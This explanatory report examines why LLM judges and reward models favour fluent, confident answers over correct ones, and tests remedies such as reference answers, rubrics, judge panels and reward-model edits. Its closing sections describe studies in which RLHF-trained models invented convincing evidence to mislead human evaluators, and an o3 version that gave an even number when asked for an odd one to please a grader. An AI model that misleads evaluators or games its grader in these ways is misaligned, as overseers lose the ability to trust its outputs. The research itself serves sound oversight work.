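In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of confident wording. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, instructing them to write authoritatively and persuasively in some cases and to be cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers, who were paid 60 pence per pair of answers and told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked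 a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to help.

| Style requested | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found a factual error in about a quarter of the assertive answers, but the crowdworkers reported errors in only one in 45. The two groups agreed much more closely on cautious answers.

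The two groups also ranked the styles in opposite orders, so a model trained on the crowdworkers' labels would learn that assertive answers are the most accurate, when the researchers found them to be the least accurate. Judging by the percentages, the researchers checked fewer than 60 answers in each style, so the difference they found between assertive and cautious answers could be chance. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers on assertive answers is much too large to be chance, but the researchers knew what they were testing and may have mislabeled some answers too.

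The study also suggests that raters' general impression of a response influences their answers to specific questions about it. Some crowdworkers saw responses that the model had written for different requests. Although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request, they reported more factual errors in these mismatched responses. A good first impression could similarly lead raters to report fewer errors.

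Overall ratings were even less informative about errors. When a separate group rated the answers from 1 to 5, a refusal to help lowered the score much more than a factual error did. In the experiment on style, assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. Better answers may also have sounded more assertive, so this doesn't prove that the tone caused the higher ratings.

Using more raters won't fix a mistake that all of them make. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematically when a model can recover what raters properly care about from their scores alone. Suppose one rater likes lists, another likes long words and both like accurate answers. Under certain assumptions, including that each rater's score is a weighted sum of such factors plus noise, a model can identify accuracy as the factor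 they share. If both raters also trust a confident tone, a developer can't separate tone from accuracy using their scores alone and would need an outside standard, such as a reference answer.

Reward models penalise doubt. Fein and colleagues tested five of them by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. All five usually preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with the doubt added, although admitting doubt was more honest. When only the right answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

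In the test of GPT-4o-mini, the judge had a reference answer, and confident wording almost never led it to choose a wrong answer over a right one. The reward models had no reference, and confident wording made them much less accurate. The reference may not fully explain this difference, because the models and questions also differed. Fein and colleagues didn't trace the reward models' preference for confidence back to particular labels, so we don't know how much of it came from raters like Hosking's.

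### Labels from other models

Developers can have a language model choose the better answer in each pair, which costs less than paying people to do it. The Bradley–Terry loss treats the model's choices the same as a person's. Suppose an LLM judge picks the more flattering answer in 80 per cent of pairs, which is within the range that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. A reward model trained only on these choices would learn to add ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, to the more flattering answer's score. It would learn to add nothing if the labels came from people who split evenly.

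Collecting more labels from the same judge would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise. Labels from several judges would help if the judges had different biases, but their errors often overlap, as they did in the test on health questions.

Labels from models may still be better than labels from people where the models are better at checking. Hosking's crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, while the best LLM judges of early 2026 agreed with more than 95 per cent of the correctness labels on JudgeBench. If such a judge labels answers it can check reliably, its labels should follow correctness closely, and style should predict them less well. On questions it can't check, its labels may follow style just as human labels do. Developers should therefore test a labelling model on the kind of question it will label.

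The source of the labels also affects how to read the 65.5 per cent figure. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the Skywork labels as human preferences, but the collection pools several datasets. If models supplied some of the labels, the figure partly measures those models' preferences.

### Rewarding only the final verdict

Some judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers can train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the simplest version, the model gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches a known correct label and 0 otherwise. With reliable labels, the model no longer learns from raters' mistakes. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful check.

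Suppose the right answer is the more polished one in 80 per cent of the training pairs. A judge that always chooses the more polished answer gets an average reward of 0.8. Training will favour it over a judge that assesses only the content and averages 0.7 because it gets only 70 per cent of the pairs right.

Using both cues doesn't help if the judge is equally unsure of every check and its mistakes are unrelated to polish. The more polished answer is right 80 per cent of the time, and the answer favoured by the check is right 70 per cent of the time. When the two differ, the polished answer is more likely to be right, so the judge gets the most reward by always choosing it. Its checks don't affect its verdicts until they are right more than 80 per cent of the time, so it has little incentive to improve them. It can still write paragraphs of apparently careful checking, because this reward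 doesn't depend on them.

If developers balance the training pairs so that the more polished answer is correct only half the time, choosing it earns 0.5 while checking still earns 0.7, so the reward now encourages the model to check. Pairing answers written in the same style has a similar effect, because the judge can't use style to choose between them.

This calculation describes incentives and does not measure real judges, whose confidence may vary from check to check. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a judge, one on balanced pairs and one on pairs in which polish predicts the label, then comparing their hard accuracy. If the calculation is roughly right, the gap between the copies should be largest on questions that were hard for the original model to check.

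### Do judges favour text they find probable?

A judge built from a language model may give higher scores to text to which the model assigns high probability. Smooth, conventional prose tends to have high probability, so the judge would be biased towards fluency. It would also favour its own writing, since a model usually assigns high probability to its own outputs.

Fein and colleagues tested a related idea. They took 4,800 answers to real users' requests, written by 24 language models, and calculated how probable each answer was according to ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of the ten, they used the measure

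$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median of } s \text{ for the other nine models}$$

where $s_m$ is the log-probability that model $m$ gives the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A high value means that the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the others. They then correlated this measure with the scores from five reward models.

The correlations were weak on average. Each reward model's correlations averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in size, or about 1 per cent of the variation in how the rewards ranked the answers. But every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size with some individual language models, equivalent to 4 to 16 per cent of the variation. Some correlations were negative, so a reward model could penalise a particular model's style as well as reward it.

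Fein and colleagues conclude that reward models are sensitive to the styles of particular language models. They may be right, but they didn't hold answer quality constant. If answers typical of one Qwen model were also better, a good judge should have scored them higher.

The result provides little evidence about whether judges favour probable text in general, because subtracting the median removes whatever is probable under all the models, including correct grammar and familiar phrasing. A reward model that gave a large bonus to any smooth, conventional answer could therefore show no correlation on this measure. A more direct test would calculate how probable the right and wrong, polished and plain versions of each answer are under the model from which the judge was built. If probability explains fluency bias, the judge should give higher scores to the more probable of two equally correct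 versions, and polish should make little difference once probability is taken into account.

There is some evidence that judges favour answers from related models. Malik and colleagues, cited by Fein and colleagues, found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. GPT-4o showed no such favouritism on the Polish legal exam, where it gave Claude's judgment two points more than that of GPT-4.1, a model from its own developer. But that comparison involved only two answers, and GPT-4o barely distinguished good work from bad.

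A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, or because it shares the mistakes in them, rather than because of their style. A model that has learned a false association between a name and a birthplace may give the wrong birthplace when it writes an answer and accept it when it judges one. It would then seem to favour its own writing even if another model had reworded every sentence.

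To test whether a judge favors its own answers because their style is familiar, researchers could have a different model reword those answers and the judge's own model reword the competing ones, without changing the claims. If the judge now prefers the competing answers, familiarity with the style is the likely cause. If it still prefers the answers that were originally its own, the researchers should check whether the claims in them are true.

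## Methods that make judges attend to correctness

Retraining can correct a judge that has learned to reward polish, but it isn't always possible or necessary. If evaluators have tests or a reference answer, they can often check the work without relying on the judge's impression. Even if they control only the prompt, they can change what the judge does before it reads an answer. The right remedy also depends on whether the judge favors fluent answers, misses errors, or both.

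### Checks from outside the judge

A test suite or proof checker isn't affected by how well an answer is written, so it removes fluency bias for whatever it covers. It also finds errors that a reader would miss. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim people care about.

When the correct answer is known, developers can try simple matching first and use an LLM judge only as a fallback, as in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026). For mathematics, a program compares the answer symbolically with the reference, and the judge marks only problems whose reference is a description in words, so it never sees a polished wrong answer to a numerical problem. For search questions, the program looks for an exact match, and the judge reconsiders the misses in case a right answer was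 phrased differently. The judge therefore can't reject an exact match, but it still sees nearly all the wrong answers and can accept about as many of them as it would without the matching step.

Giving the judge a reference answer mainly improves its detection of errors. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs from HaluEval QA, where each question has one correct answer. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no evidence, 0.852 with the relevant source text, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. They caution that part of the gain is mechanical, because a correct answer in this dataset repeats the reference.

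The same remedy failed for summaries. A judge that compared each summary with one written by a person did no better than a judge with no evidence, and it marked correct sentences as wrong, probably because a good summary can include a true detail that the reference leaves out. When the judge had the original article instead, its balanced accuracy was 0.769. A reference answer therefore suits questions with one right answer, and source text suits open-ended work. If the user doesn't have the source, a search tool may find it, but the judge then depends on what the search returns.

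Some judges ignore a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced true reference answers with false ones and told 13 judges to mark by the reference provided. On science questions with a random false reference, GPT-4o's accuracy in marking by the reference fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3. Accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent for Qwen3-30B, but only to 85.2 for the version that reasons before answering. More detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem.

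A judge's tendency to trust its own knowledge over the references is a serious weakness when the facts have changed since its training. It matters less in ordinary marking, because the references in the experiment were false, and a judge that trusted its own knowledge instead had the facts right.

Giving a judge a reference answer doesn't necessarily remove its fluency bias. GPT-4o-mini had a reference answer throughout the hedging experiment and still preferred the more confident of two correct answers.

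### Changing only the prompt

A judge that has no reference answer can write its own. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions, then gave each model its own answer as the reference for marking other models' work. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, this worked better than ordinary step-by-step judging for models that could correctly answer more than half of the questions. The threshold will probably differ on other tasks.

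With ordinary judging, all 11 models were too lenient, and the share of MMLU-Pro answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points too high. They were much worse at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting right ones, even on questions they had answered correctly themselves. Being able to answer a question evidently didn't ensure that a model would reject a wrong answer to it.

Suppose a judge first solves each question itself, gets 70 per cent right, and passes only answers that match its own. It passes 70 per cent of right answers and rejects the other 30 per cent. A wrong answer passes only if the judge made the same mistake. If that happens on a third of the questions the judge gets wrong, it accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers. Polish doesn't affect whether two answers match, so solving first should reduce fluency bias as well as catch errors. Lin and colleagues didn't vary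 style, so the effect on fluency bias is still a prediction.

For long answers, the judge can list the claims and check them one by one instead of forming a single impression. This separates any mistake from the good prose around it. The closest evidence comes from the peer-review tests, where judges caught a larger share of errors when they worked passage by passage, and also when they checked statements against tables. None of those tests measured fluency bias.

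False alarms accumulate under this method. If a judge flags 3 per cent of sound claims, an answer with ten sound claims has a 26 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. In the summary test by Kumar and colleagues, about a quarter of the judge's flags were wrong even when it had the article. An answer can also draw a false conclusion from true claims, so the judge has to check the inference separately.

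The user can also set the rubric before the judge sees any answers. Otherwise the judge may choose criteria that favour the answer it already prefers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how consistently judges compare six answers to the same question. When judges wrote their own rubrics, contradictions between verdicts on the same pair shown in opposite orders fell by 16.1 per cent. Contradictions in the overall ranking, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell by 11.0 per cent.

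However, a judge can be consistent without being correct. One that always chose the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures. A rubric reduces fluency bias only if its criteria exclude style, and it improves detection only if they direct the judge to something it can check. Even the elaborate rubric procedure that helped two judges detect the illegal tutoring business didn't help a third.

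### When pooling judges helps

Pooling judges' verdicts reduces the mistakes that they make independently. If three judges each accept 20 per cent of wrong answers, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them accepts about 10 per cent. But if they all accept the same wrong answers, the majority still accepts 20 per cent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, expressed the value of a panel as an equivalent number of independent judges:

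$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. A panel of ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, averaging 92 per cent on 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was 93.3 per cent accurate. Choosing models from different companies didn't help, since their errors overlapped about as much as those of three Gemini models.

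Strong and weak models shared few errors, so adding five judges based on the small models to six frontier ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend such mixtures, but on RewardBench the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than the three frontier models alone. The small models averaged only 66 per cent there, so their errors lowered the panel's accuracy more than their independence raised it. On a set of safety comparisons, where the two groups were almost equally accurate, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3 per cent.

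*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar limit with a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

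Even among the unanimous verdicts in the main test, 29 of 319 were wrong. However, Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of the sentences.

Neither study varied style, but the same reasoning applies to fluency bias. If every judge favours polished writing, voting makes the panel's preference more stable but does not reduce it. Pooling also fails when every judge is too lenient, as happened with the invalid comments on students' programs.

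### Correcting a reward model's scores

Reward models don't follow instructions in a prompt, but their users can adjust the scores. The simplest length control subtracts a fixed amount per character. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tests a penalty of 0.001 points per character, so an answer with 1,000 extra characters loses one extra point. It also tests a regression method, which estimates how a model's scores change with length and subtracts that trend.

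Their own method edits the model's internal activity while it scores an answer. The method finds neurons whose activity tracks one of five surface features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and holds them at their median values so that they can't pass on differences in the feature.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a more selective edit, aimed at Markdown formatting. They took 500 pairs, each made up of a formatted answer and a copy with only the formatting removed, both written by a language model. They ran both versions through the reward model and used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break a model's activity into simpler features, to identify which features became active. They then selected the ten features whose activity rose most strongly and consistently across pairs when formatting was present. One feature of this kind responds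 to the asterisks that mark bold text.

To score a new answer, SteerRM sets those ten features to zero and rebuilds the reward model's internal activity from the rest. The model then continues its calculation as usual. Its weights don't change, so the user can switch the edit off.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of two reward models on RM-Bench with different corrections. In the last row, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers directly, without the autoencoder.

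| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX | Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX | Neuron edits | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| Skywork | None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Skywork | SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Skywork | Direct subtraction | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |

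Direct subtraction nearly eliminated the model's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, even though it had the best hard accuracy. With length regression, FsfairX kept most of that ability but replaced its original bias with one towards the plainer answer.

SteerRM reduced Skywork's gap between easy and hard accuracy from 41.6 to 27.4 points. Across six reward models, it raised hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points and lowered easy accuracy by 5.1. Normal accuracy fell slightly in all six, so the method reduces fluency bias without improving error detection. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from length, which RM-Bench also varies and SteerRM doesn't target.

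Shinoda and colleagues present their neuron edits as a way to avoid the trade-off between easy and hard cases. On RM-Bench, the edits avoided it mainly because they had little effect. Hard accuracy fell by 0.8 points for FsfairX and rose by 1.9 points for a second model. The crude length penalty helped both models more, without lowering normal accuracy.

### Retraining on altered answers

Causal data augmentation is meant to fix both failures by adding altered answers to the training data. In Crome, a version by Srivastava and colleagues, a language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of those qualities. The reward model trains on the original and the rewrite, with the better one labeled as preferred, which should train it to detect errors.

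To discourage attention to style, Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is now relevant, so the model has no good reason to prefer one. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

which is lowest when the scores are equal. Developers don't have to name the misleading features in advance, whereas the retraining in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* targeted features that the researchers had chosen.

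With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2 to 87.8 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. In a run where a different model wrote the alterations, accuracy rose from 60.0 to 67.9 per cent on reWordBench, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant material while keeping the meaning. But Crome trailed RRM by about three points in some tests on Chat-Hard, a part of RewardBench with subtle and distracting comparisons.

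A model trained with tie labels can learn to give equal scores whenever both answers are off topic and still reward polish in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues found that every version with tied pairs beat the version without them, so learning to ignore polish does seem to carry over to relevant answers to some extent. The best version on reWordBench used tied pairs of answers to the original question, rewritten to match in content but not in style.

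### Rewarding the right verdict for the right reasons

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained a judge to base its verdict on specific differences between two answers. For the plain £100 answer and the polished £96 answer to the coat question, it would work as follows:

1. It lists the differences, with quotations, and marks each as material or immaterial. Dividing £80 by 0.8 instead of adding 20 per cent to it is material. Better punctuation is immaterial, because the question didn't ask for it.
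2. It turns the material differences into a rubric, with criteria such as "treats the discount as a share of the original price".
3. It compares the answers on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and chooses a winner.

A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the training examples. It wrote each rubric from the question and the list of differences, without the full answers, which made it harder to invent criteria based on the answers' style. Chen and colleagues discarded examples that reached the wrong verdict or misquoted an answer. They used 50,000 of the rest to teach smaller models the procedure, then trained those models further with reinforcement learning on 5,000 difficult comparisons.

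The reward in that last stage is

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{match}}$$

where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for the right winner and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{match}}$ measures how well the judge's differences and criteria match a reference list from the larger model. Suppose the list for the coat has two points, and the judge's points match them with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. If it chooses £100, its reward is 1 × (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. If it chooses £100 only because that answer is shorter, the reward is zero. It also gets zero for finding the mistake and then choosing £96.

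A judge could raise its reward by listing dozens of differences or by writing one vague point that matches every item. To prevent this, the scoring counts at most as many points as the reference list has items, and each point can match only one item.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded only for its verdict. Its accuracy rose from 84.2 to 85.4 per cent on RewardBench but fell from 73.5 to 71.8 per cent on RM-Bench, where the full reward raised accuracy to 76.1 per cent. Correct verdicts without the right evidence rose from 11.5 to 21.6 per cent with the verdict-only reward and fell to 5.1 per cent with the full reward. This is good evidence that rewarding only the final verdict can encourage shortcuts.

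The next table compares RightDiff with other judges on RM-Bench, in per cent.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff, 8B | 76.1 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 |
| JudgeLRM, 8B | 74.4 | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| RM-R1, 7B | 72.4 | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 54.4 | 64.4 |

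RightDiff has the best overall score, but its lead over JudgeLRM comes almost entirely from chat. In mathematics, where errors are clearest, it trails JudgeLRM by more than ten points. The two proprietary judges are the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so beating them is weak evidence of how RightDiff compares with current models. Chen and colleagues don't report separate easy, normal and hard accuracies, so it is unclear how much of the overall gain comes from less fluency bias and how much from better error detection.

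Also, the only differences counted as correct are those a larger model listed, and another model checks whether the judge's points match them. If the larger model misses an error, a judge that finds it may get no credit.

People who can't retrain a judge can prompt it to follow the same steps, but it will probably be less accurate than a trained one. On comparisons with human labels, a model that was only prompted to follow the format was right 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for the trained judge.

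### What the remedies cost

A judge that ignores presentation can't reward real clarity. Sun and colleagues found formatting features in the reward model Skywork. When they removed those features from another reward model, Tulu, its normal accuracy fell from 73.8 to 63.4 per cent. They suggest that Tulu was using the features to assess clarity or structure. If clarity matters to the user, scoring it separately is safer than leaving it mixed with correctness.

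Stricter judges also reject more good work. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people checked an LLM judge's marks for legal answers by GPT-4o. The judge had accepted only 3 per cent of the wrong answers but rejected 15 per cent of the right ones, sometimes because they were not specific enough. It therefore put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1 per cent, when the true figure was 72.0. Rejecting that many right answers may be acceptable if the judge sends doubtful answers to a person, but not if it decides alone which answers to discard.

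A judge can also switch from one surface cue to another. If a developer penalises length but the training labels still favour confident answers, the judge can rely more on confidence. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid this without naming the cues. The method divides the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the score from only one. Training also removes from the unused part anything that predicts raters' choices.

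Papers on this method report less sensitivity to length and flattery, but the method has no independent way to distinguish a good reason for preferring a response from a misleading cue. If length predicts the raters' choices, training favors including it in the part of the judge that determines the score. Limiting how much information that part can hold may exclude length, but only if other features predict the choices better.

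### Choosing a remedy

1. If a program can check the work, use its result and leave the judge only what the program can't cover.
2. Otherwise, test the judge on right and wrong answers in polished and plain versions, to find out which failure it has.
3. If it misses errors, give it a reference answer for questions with one right answer, or the source text for open-ended work. Without either, have it solve the problem first, provided that it can usually do so. Divide long work into claims.
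4. If style changes its verdict, use a rubric that excludes style for an LLM judge. For a reward model, try a length penalty or an internal edit when one known cue is to blame, and retraining on altered answers when there are several or the cue is unknown.
5. Add more judges only if their combined verdict beats the best single judge on examples with known answers.
6. Repeat the test on new items, including styles that the remedy didn't target. Reject the remedy if hard accuracy rises but normal accuracy falls substantially, or if the judge now rejects too much correct work.

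## What happens when models are trained or selected by such judges

When developers use a judge's grades to choose which answers users see, or to train the model that writes them, the judge's mistakes affect the answers as well as the grades. The simplest form of selection is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers to one question and the user gets the one the judge grades highest.

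### Picking the best of four answers

The illustrative judge from the section on testing scores right answers 0.8 points higher than wrong ones, and polished answers 1.3 points higher than plain ones. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers are right and half are polished, independently of each other. The table shows what happens when the judge picks the highest-scoring of four answers.

| Kind of answer | Judge's score | Share of answers written | Share of answers picked |
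|---|---|---|---|
| Right, polished | 8.2 | 15% | 47.8% |
| Wrong, polished | 7.4 | 35% | 46.0% |
| Right, plain | 6.9 | 15% | 4.7% |
| Wrong, plain | 6.1 | 35% | 1.5% |

The judge picks a right, polished answer whenever at least one of the four is both right and polished, which has probability 1 − 0.85⁴, or 47.8 per cent. It picks a wrong, polished answer when at least one is polished but no polished answer is right, which has probability 0.85⁴ − 0.5⁴. The other two figures follow in the same way.

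Overall, the user gets a right answer about 53 per cent of the time. Picking at random would give 30 per cent, and a perfect judge would give 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴), because it would pick a right answer whenever there was one. The bias therefore removes about half of the improvement that a perfect judge would give over picking at random.

The share of polished answers rises from 50 to 94 per cent, much more than the share of correct ones. Of the wrong answers that reach the user, 97 per cent are polished, so a user who relies on sloppy writing to spot errors will miss almost all of them. After selection, plain answers are more likely to be right than polished ones (76 per cent against 51 per cent), because the judge picks a plain answer only when all four candidates are plain, and then it chooses by correctness alone.

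This judge picks a correct answer more often when it has more answers to choose from. With 16, it picks a correct one 93 per cent of the time, because they nearly always include an answer that is both correct and polished, and such an answer always gets the top score. But this result depends on the judge deducting 0.8 points for every error, which real judges don't do.

### When every answer is polished

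Training on the judge's scores changes what the model writes, which selection does not. Polish is probably easier to learn than correctness, since one style can suit thousands of questions while each question needs its own right answer. Suppose the model learns to polish everything but is still right only 30 per cent of the time. Every answer then gets the same 1.3-point bonus for polish, so only correctness separates the answers, as in the uniformly polished collection in the testing section. The judge picks a right answer from four 76 per cent of the time, as often as a judge with no fluency bias would. The bonus also cancels in training methods that reinforce an answer for scoring above the average of the model's other answers to the same question, because it raises the answer's score and the average by the same amount.

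For a model that already writes well, the limit is therefore how many errors the judge detects. The next table is based on three assumptions: every answer is polished, the judge never marks a right answer as wrong, and it chooses at random among the answers where it notices no error.

| Errors the judge notices | Right picks, best of 4 | Right picks, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
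| 50% | 45% | 46% |
| 90% | 68% | 81% |
| All | 76% | 99.7% |

The extra 12 answers barely help a judge that misses half the errors. For every 30 right answers, it misses the errors in 35 wrong ones, so at most 46 per cent (30/65) of its picks can be right.

The bonus cancels only if it is the same for right and wrong answers. Another judge described in the testing section adds 0.3 points for polish to right answers and 2.3 to wrong ones. When all the answers are polished, it scores wrong ones at 8.4 and right ones at 7.2, so it picks a right answer only when all four are right, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. A less extreme version could occur when polish hides errors, because a wrong answer gains a lot from an explanation that conceals its mistake and a right answer has no mistake to conceal.

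Polish also has to reach a ceiling for answers to get equal bonuses. Answers can always get longer, so a judge that rewards each extra paragraph may never give them all the same bonus.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder for people to detect. RLHF usually means training a language model to get high scores from a reward model. The language models tested had about 7 billion parameters and are now far out of date.

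In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, then argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it separately with two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

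People then judged answers the models gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The table shows how often the evaluators accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that both models got wrong.

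| Task and training signal | Before training | After training | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

After the models were trained, the evaluators' overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

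The reading model had learned to write more consistent arguments and to invent more believable evidence, such as statistics. Its arguments were more fluent, but inventing evidence is more than a change in fluency because it adds false claims.

The trained model's programs became less readable, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. No reward model scored these programs during training, so the 18-point rise is evidence about weak tests. It still shows that training can make errors harder to find without making the work look better.

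### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR, 2026) argue that bugs may have caused much of this effect. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98 per cent of the reading questions. The starting model that Wen's team had released already chose B 88.5 per cent of the time.

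Chandna and colleagues found three problems in the code:

- The model in training received only the beginning of each story, fewer than 500 tokens out of about 5,000. When they had GPT-4o check these excerpts, it classed 86 to 88 per cent as too short to determine the answer.
- The reward models didn't receive the story at all. They scored an argument from the question, the two answers and the argument itself.
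- In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

In the reading task, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so making the arguments sound better was almost the only way to raise the score.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 in the original experiment.

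They also ran a version with the newer model and the reasoning step, but again without the missing text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story made a large difference. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had when they reran the original code. This weakens their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the fall, because changing the model and the prompt was enough to prevent it. Still, a run that raises the judge's score without improving accuracy is a bad outcome.

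The critics consider it clear in theory that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. They did not repeat the human study or retrain models for the other two experiments. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but it is still disputed whether ordinary RLHF would produce such models.

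The original authors replied that they left the information out deliberately, because people with limited time can't check long articles either, and human judges in earlier research on AI debate weren't given the full text. They added that training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. Chandna and colleagues answered that the judges in the debate research had other help in deciding what was true, and that the original paper doesn't mention these choices.

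The reply is a reasonable defence of withholding the source from the reward model, which can stand for a supervisor who has no time to read it. It is less convincing for the model in training, because a model that answers questions about a document normally receives the document. Wen's human evaluators also had the passage. The 24-point rise is therefore best read as a result about training in which neither the model nor the reward model has the passage. The corrected run gave the story to both, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better-informed judge.

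### Models that learn what their grader wants

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a model can learn to persuade a judge without knowing that the judge exists. A more capable model may instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, these researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research measured it in four versions of OpenAI's o3. The versions came from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

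In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. A late version of the model answered 4. Such examples don't easily yield a reliable measurement, because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect a test and behave differently. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treated a chosen claim as true.

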